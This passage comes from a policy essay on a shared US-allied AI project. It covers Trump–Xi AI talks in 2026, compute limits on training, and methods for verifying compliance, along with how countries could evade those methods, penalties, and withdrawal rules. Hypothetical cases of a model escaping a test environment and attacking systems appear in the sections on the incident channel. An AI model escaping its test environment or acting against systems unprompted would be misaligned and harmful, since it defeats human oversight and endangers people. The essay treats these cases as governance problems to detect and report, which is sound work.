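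This arrangement survived later conflicts because neither side could easily run the station alone. After the American space shuttle retired in 2011, Russian capsules were the only way to bring crews to the station until 2020, and the price of a seat for an American rose to about $90 million. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but made an exception for the station. After the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia announced that it would leave after 2024, then agreed in 2023 to stay until 2028. The two countries kept flying each other's crews during this time. Other joint work ended, including a European-Russian mission to Mars.

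Those events are more encouraging about how long such a project can last than about whether one can be started. The United States invited Russia soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, when relations were good and Russia needed the money. China in 2026 is richer and more capable than Russia was then, and it is openly competing with the United States.

Making two countries depend on each other would also be harder in AI. A country can use a Russian thruster for twenty years without learning to build one, but anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them. In the closest AI equivalent to the station, the countries would keep their own models and data centres and share only what they need to work on together, such as incident reports and safety tests.

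China never joined the International Space Station, and since 2011 American law has made cooperation very difficult. The Wolf Amendment, a clause that Congress added to a spending law and has repeated since, bars NASA from using its funds to cooperate directly with China unless officials certify, among other things, that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. The original clause also covered the White House's science and technology office. Exclusion may have protected American technology, but it didn't stop China from building its own space station, which it finished assembling in 2022, and it left the United States with no say over that station. Congress could easily pass a similar ban for AI, so a president who wanted to include China would need congressional support early.

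### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They discussed AI each time but adopted neither inspections nor limits on training. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese academic account, credits the first meeting, in Beijing, with making the approach to AI more pragmatic.

At the September meeting in Washington, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House didn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what the two governments would have to tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US government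 would probably tell China if an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, but it might prefer not to if the model escaped and did no visible damage.

Bessent told an audience in New York before the November meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. Such an exchange would be useful even between rivals, because each is safer if the other keeps control of its AI. But some tests also show how to get dangerous help from a model, so each side would probably hold back the most revealing ones.

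#### Differing accounts of Shenzhen

American and Chinese accounts of the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November don't match. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

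The official Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), mentions neither agreement. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump proposes closer cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. The two sides did agree to write an action plan for stable relations, which could include AI.

Beijing may have accepted the military principle without announcing it, or American officials may have mistaken a general remark about human control for a commitment. Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear, because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of launching a "major military operation". A drone that picked its own target would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that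 neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Trump and Xi remain far apart in their public positions on global AI rules, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day they met. In September Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi's appeal for cooperation fits better with a project like Forethought's, but the official Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting include no offer from him to limit Chinese training or admit inspectors. China's support for global rules is therefore only weak evidence that it would accept the terms of good standing.

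Chips also remain in dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who expects progress to be easier on farm trade than on AI or export controls. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that new American restrictions on chips would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

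Better terms for China could start with the incident channel, because neither side would have to trust the other with a model. The two governments could agree on a written definition of an incident, for example any case in which a model gets out of a test environment or attacks a system without being instructed to, and require each other to report incidents within 24 hours. They could then exchange test results, and only later discuss limits on training. If either side learns of a serious incident from the press because the other didn't report it, it will have little reason to trust the other's promises about training runs, which are much easier to hide.

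## Checking compliance, and what happens when a country breaks the terms or leaves

Forethought's draft treaty mainly requires members and countries in good standing not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without the project's approval. It includes little about how to detect secret training runs, no penalties short of losing good standing, and no procedure for leaving.

### Whether developers have overtaken the limit

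The largest training run with a public estimate falls just below the limit. According to Our World in Data, a website that publishes Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that even Epoch AI's firmest estimates may be off by a factor of three in either direction. The true figure could therefore be almost 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the record keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2027.

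So nobody can show that a developer has passed the limit, but one probably will pass it within months. More seriously, developers can build frontier models with far less compute than the limit allows. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A country that learned Anthropic's methods could therefore train a comparable model with a tenth of the compute the treaty allows.

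backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. McCandlish spoke of most Claude models, which leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big run, delayed until January, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

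A single compute total can also mislead because some kinds of training add more ability per operation than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-high, whose reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training but improved the model far more per operation.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers set limits based partly on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss doesn't depend on later training, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure its loss, whereas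 they can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran.

Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP. Lowering the treaty's limit that far would cover more of the dangerous models but make cheating much easier to hide. The table shows how long a secret cluster would take to reach each limit if every H100 did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

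| Secret cluster | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 41 weeks | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 4 weeks | 41 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 4 weeks | 41 weeks |

The members could require a report for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and approval for any above 10²⁶. Inspectors could also use Forethought's test to check whether models from the smaller reported runs can automate AI research. If the project keeps raising the limit shortly after an American company passes it, the limit no longer restrains anyone.

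### What each check can detect

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten checks that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. The paper is about American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think the same checks could support an international agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before inspectors can no longer find it. The table combines the findings of both papers with newer research designs.

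| Method | What it can detect | When members could use it | How a country could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | New chips that go missing | Sample checks within a year | Forge papers, or use older chips |
| On-site inspection | Missing or undeclared chips at a known site | Now | Install dummy machines, delay entry |
| Remote video | The same, less reliably | Within a year | Stage or fake the footage |
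| Location signals from chips | Installed chips that have moved | Within a year | Keep chips offline |
| Satellite images | Sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts | Now | Disguise the site, or build smaller ones |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Now, if power companies cooperate | Hide among factories, or generate power on site |
| Recorded network traffic | Undeclared work at a known site | After more research | Use a connection nobody records |
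| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Once the law protects them | Employ few people and watch them closely |

A register would work best for new chips, because so few companies make them. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten secret clusters of 100,000 chips, though the missing chips are probably spread among many owners.

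Inspectors who count the chips in a building also have to make sure the chips are real. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say that non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers stood in for servers already shipped, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check people's credentials and test that the equipment runs.

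*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. The US agency that enforces export controls already struggles to do its checks. The administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency in 2027, less than a thousandth of the cost of a $500 billion project, so the project could easily afford a larger inspectorate. If members won't pay for one, they probably don't intend to enforce the limit.

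A trusted server can also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This check is cheap and reveals nothing about the chip's work, but it doesn't help while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Belfield describes a related check in which auditors send a challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

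Large data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chillers that look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one small test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a country actively hides its sites.

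The larger of those clusters would need 41 weeks to reach Forethought's limit but only four weeks to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. So satellites and registers are fairly well suited for enforcing the limit in the draft, but not for enforcing one low enough to cover most of this year's Claude models.

#### Checking the work at known sites

Checking compliance by the United States is difficult for a different reason. Its largest data centres are in plain view, but it is unclear what they are doing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that one site could complete more than 20 such runs in a month, and expected Colossus 2 in Memphis to more than double that number by the end of 2026. At 40 runs a month, a site would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 38 days.

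*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped, coded fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. If inspectors later ask, the operator has to show that its declared jobs would have produced exactly that traffic. The inspectors don't have to trust the chips, which should appeal to allies who fear an American backdoor.

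In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job and the chip time it used. They argue that with extra audits the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in seven weeks. Audits this accurate could show whether a company had broadly slowed down, but they could not rule out a single secret run.

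Staff may be the best source of evidence about such a training run, since training a frontier model takes many engineers. But an American engineer who told a Dutch inspector about a classified project could go to prison. The treaty would need to make it legal in every member country to report to the international project's inspectors, and offer whistleblowers money and a place to live abroad if they lost their jobs or felt unsafe.

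### Penalties, from mildest to harshest

Most alarms would probably be false. Suppose 1,000 large data centres are monitored and two are breaking the rules. A system that catches both but also flags 2% of the others would raise about 22 alarms, about 20 of them false. An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection before any penalty, and a country that refuses the inspection should face the same penalty as one that fails it.

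Suspending a member's vote does the project little harm and is easy to reverse, but it can distort other decisions. Under Forethought's main proposal, six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision. If three founders that opposed an American plan lost their votes, and the threshold fell to two thirds of the remaining six, the United States would need three partners instead of five. The treaty could keep the requirement at six so that no country gained by suspending an opponent.

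The project's fastest penalty would be to cut off a country's API access, which it could do within hours. The effect would be limited, because the country could turn to free models. A cutoff would also harm hospitals and companies that had nothing to do with the breach, so the project might leave existing services running and withhold only new models.

Belfield sees access to advanced chips as a key incentive to comply, and would let only countries that accept inspection import them. Cutting off a country's supply would work slowly because its installed chips would keep running. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If the world's total grows at the same pace, a country without new chips would lose half its share of that total in nine months and three quarters in eighteen. China would lose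 less because it makes some of its own chips.

Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows that the United States is willing to expel a partner. In an AI project, expulsion could backfire, because the expelled country would no longer have a member's duty to respect the training limit and would keep the knowledge its researchers had gained. The other members should expel a country only if they can also deny it chips, and they should offer to restore it to good standing if it admits inspectors.

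The treaty should bar an accused member from voting on its own case, because the current draft would let the United States block any penalty against itself. Two thirds of the other eight founders, which again means six, could then penalize any member. The UN Charter similarly requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes about settling it.

### If the United States breaks the terms

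The United States could breach the treaty unintentionally, because without a licensing law the government couldn't reliably stop an American company from training a model above 10²⁷ FLOP. If Nesov's guess about Anthropic's next run is right, the United States might be in breach on the day the treaty took effect. Before paying anything, partners should therefore ask Congress to put the limit into American law.

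A deliberate breach is harder to deal with, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. A later president might decide the project was holding the country back, and the legal form of the agreement affects how easily that president could drop it.

| Form | What the United States needs to join | How a later president could drop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Give notice, unless Congress has forbidden it | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in force from 1972 until the United States left in 2002 |
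| Agreement by the president alone | The president's signature | Give notice | Paris Agreement on climate, which the United States left, rejoined and decided to leave again |
| Non-binding declaration | An official's signature | Ignore it | Pax Silica |

President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate, so the Senate's approval is weaker protection than it looks. It still has some value, because a treaty that wins two thirds of the Senate has support in both parties. The missile treaty lasted through several changes of government, while American policy on the Paris Agreement, which never went to the Senate, has changed with the party in power. A declaration has almost no legal value, though other countries may be less willing to sign another one with a government that ignores it.

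Congress can make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. In 2023 it passed a law that bars the president from taking the United States out of NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Partners could ask for the same clause in the law that approves an AI treaty, although the courts might not enforce it against a president. Even with that clause, the United States could break the rules while remaining a member, or Congress could override the treaty with a new law, as it overrode Roosevelt's promises to Britain on atomic cooperation.

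The partners could respond fastest by withholding their signatures from the shutdown system and unlocking their own copy of the weights, if the project had built both. They could also stop paying instalments within weeks, but Washington could replace that money because the eight allied founders would supply only about a sixth of a $500 billion budget. Refusing to deliver new chips and service chipmaking machines would hurt more, but it would take months and invite retaliation.

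Partners are more likely to respond to an American breach if the response benefits them. The treaty might say, for example, that a serious breach immediately releases them from their payments and gives them ownership of the project's machines in their countries. Releasing them from the training limit as well would be a mistake, because they have too few chips to catch up and other countries would take the release as permission to race.

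### Leaving with four months' notice

Because the draft has no exit clause, the general law of treaties would apply. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* quotes the relevant articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A country can leave at any time if all the parties agree. Otherwise, it can leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A country can also leave because of an unforeseen change of circumstances, but only if the change removes an essential basis for the agreement and radically transforms the remaining duties. Finke thinks a likely case would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

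The rules on leaving a treaty are vague enough that each side in a dispute could claim to be right. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United Nations still doesn't recognise its departure. An AI treaty should therefore state who may leave, for what reasons and how soon.

Finke's study of agreements that limit AI recommends letting a country leave after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a non-member suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The members would want to be free of the limit before the data centre was ready. Developers planned at least 12 months for a gigawatt-scale site, but the study recommends four because the fastest completion of any frontier data centre took about that long. Four months falls at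 the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier survey, so most of them require longer notice. The Paris Agreement requires a year, and the New START nuclear treaty required three months.

This reasoning only partly applies to a shared project. Finke wants members to be able to leave quickly because an outsider may be catching up. In a shared project, the other members also need protection from a departing member, which may host their data centres, hold a share of the key or make an essential component. If Canada hosted most of the allied machines, the others would need 12 months to build a replacement site, but New Zealand could leave in four months without causing much trouble.

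The notice period could therefore depend on a country's role, with four months for a member that only pays and votes and 12 months for one that hosts machines or supplies something irreplaceable. The United States would be in the second group and would probably object to waiting a year in an emergency, but it could ask the other members to suspend the limit temporarily instead of leaving.

A notice period also gives the departing country time to prepare. In four months, a site capable of 40 GPT-4-sized runs a month could do 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times the limit. The limit and inspections should continue until the day the country leaves, and inspections should become more frequent once it gives notice.

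#### What a leaver keeps

If the project bought back a departing member's shares immediately and at full value, nervous members might all rush to leave. It could instead repay the original investment over five years and stop if the former member trained AI above the limit. An allied founder that had paid $9.4 billion would receive about $1.9 billion a year as long as it stayed within the limit. A member expelled for cheating might forfeit some of its repayment.

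When a country leaves the project, its researchers will still remember what they learned. The project could bar them from similar work for a year, as some companies do with former employees, though their own government would have to enforce this. It could also let them stay with the project after their country leaves. A country that follows the rules for leaving should keep the right to use inventions from its time as a member. Otherwise, its companies would be reluctant to contribute their best ideas.

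Inspectors can watch someone destroy a drive that holds a model, but they can't prove that no other copy exists. Copies that need a renewed certificate to run are safer. The project could keep renewing the certificate for an older model for another year to give public services time to switch.

**Chips.** Possession would matter more than ownership, because nobody could make the United States hand over the equipment on its soil. If a $500 billion project built 13 gigawatts of capacity and placed half abroad, each side would hold computing equipment worth about $170 billion. If the project then broke up and each side kept what it held, the eight allied founders would have half the equipment after paying for about a sixth of it. Washington would probably demand compensation for the difference in advance, and the allies could reasonably agree, because the equipment would be their best security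 against an American exit.

### From a suspicion to a decision

An example timeline shows how quickly members would have to act. Suppose someone starts a secret training run on day 0 and the project notices the unexplained electricity use that same day, which is an optimistic assumption. The run might be at a known site that can do 40 GPT-4-sized runs a month, or in a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s.

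| Day | Step | Progress towards 10²⁷ FLOP at the known site | Progress in the hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The project notices the load and asks for an explanation | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | The host's time to answer runs out | 18% | 2% |
| 21 | Inspectors enter | 55% | 7% |
| 35 | They finish comparing logs, chips and traffic | 92% | 12% |
| 56 | The accused has replied, and the other founders vote | 147% | 19% |

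Eight weeks would be fast for nine governments and soon enough to stop the hidden cluster. But the known site would pass the limit on about day 38, before the accused country had finished its defence. Lee expects a site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027, so that site could reach the limit in a week.

Four months' notice would leave enough time for the vote if the inspection ran on schedule. A country that announced its departure on day 7, the deadline for its explanation, would remain a member until about day 129, more than ten weeks after the vote. But if it kept the inspectors out for an extra 11 weeks, it would be gone before the vote. The treaty should bar members from leaving while an inspection is open, and should limit how long an inspection may last so that other members can't use one to keep a member from leaving.

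The project would need the power to pause large jobs at the known site within about three days of an unexplained reading, until inspectors had seen the logs, because a longer notice period wouldn't stop the run there. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year to own and run a one-gigawatt site, a mistaken two-week pause would cost about $330 million. The members could share that cost if the suspicion proved wrong, which would make a host more willing to accept the pause and give the others a reason not to demand one lightly.
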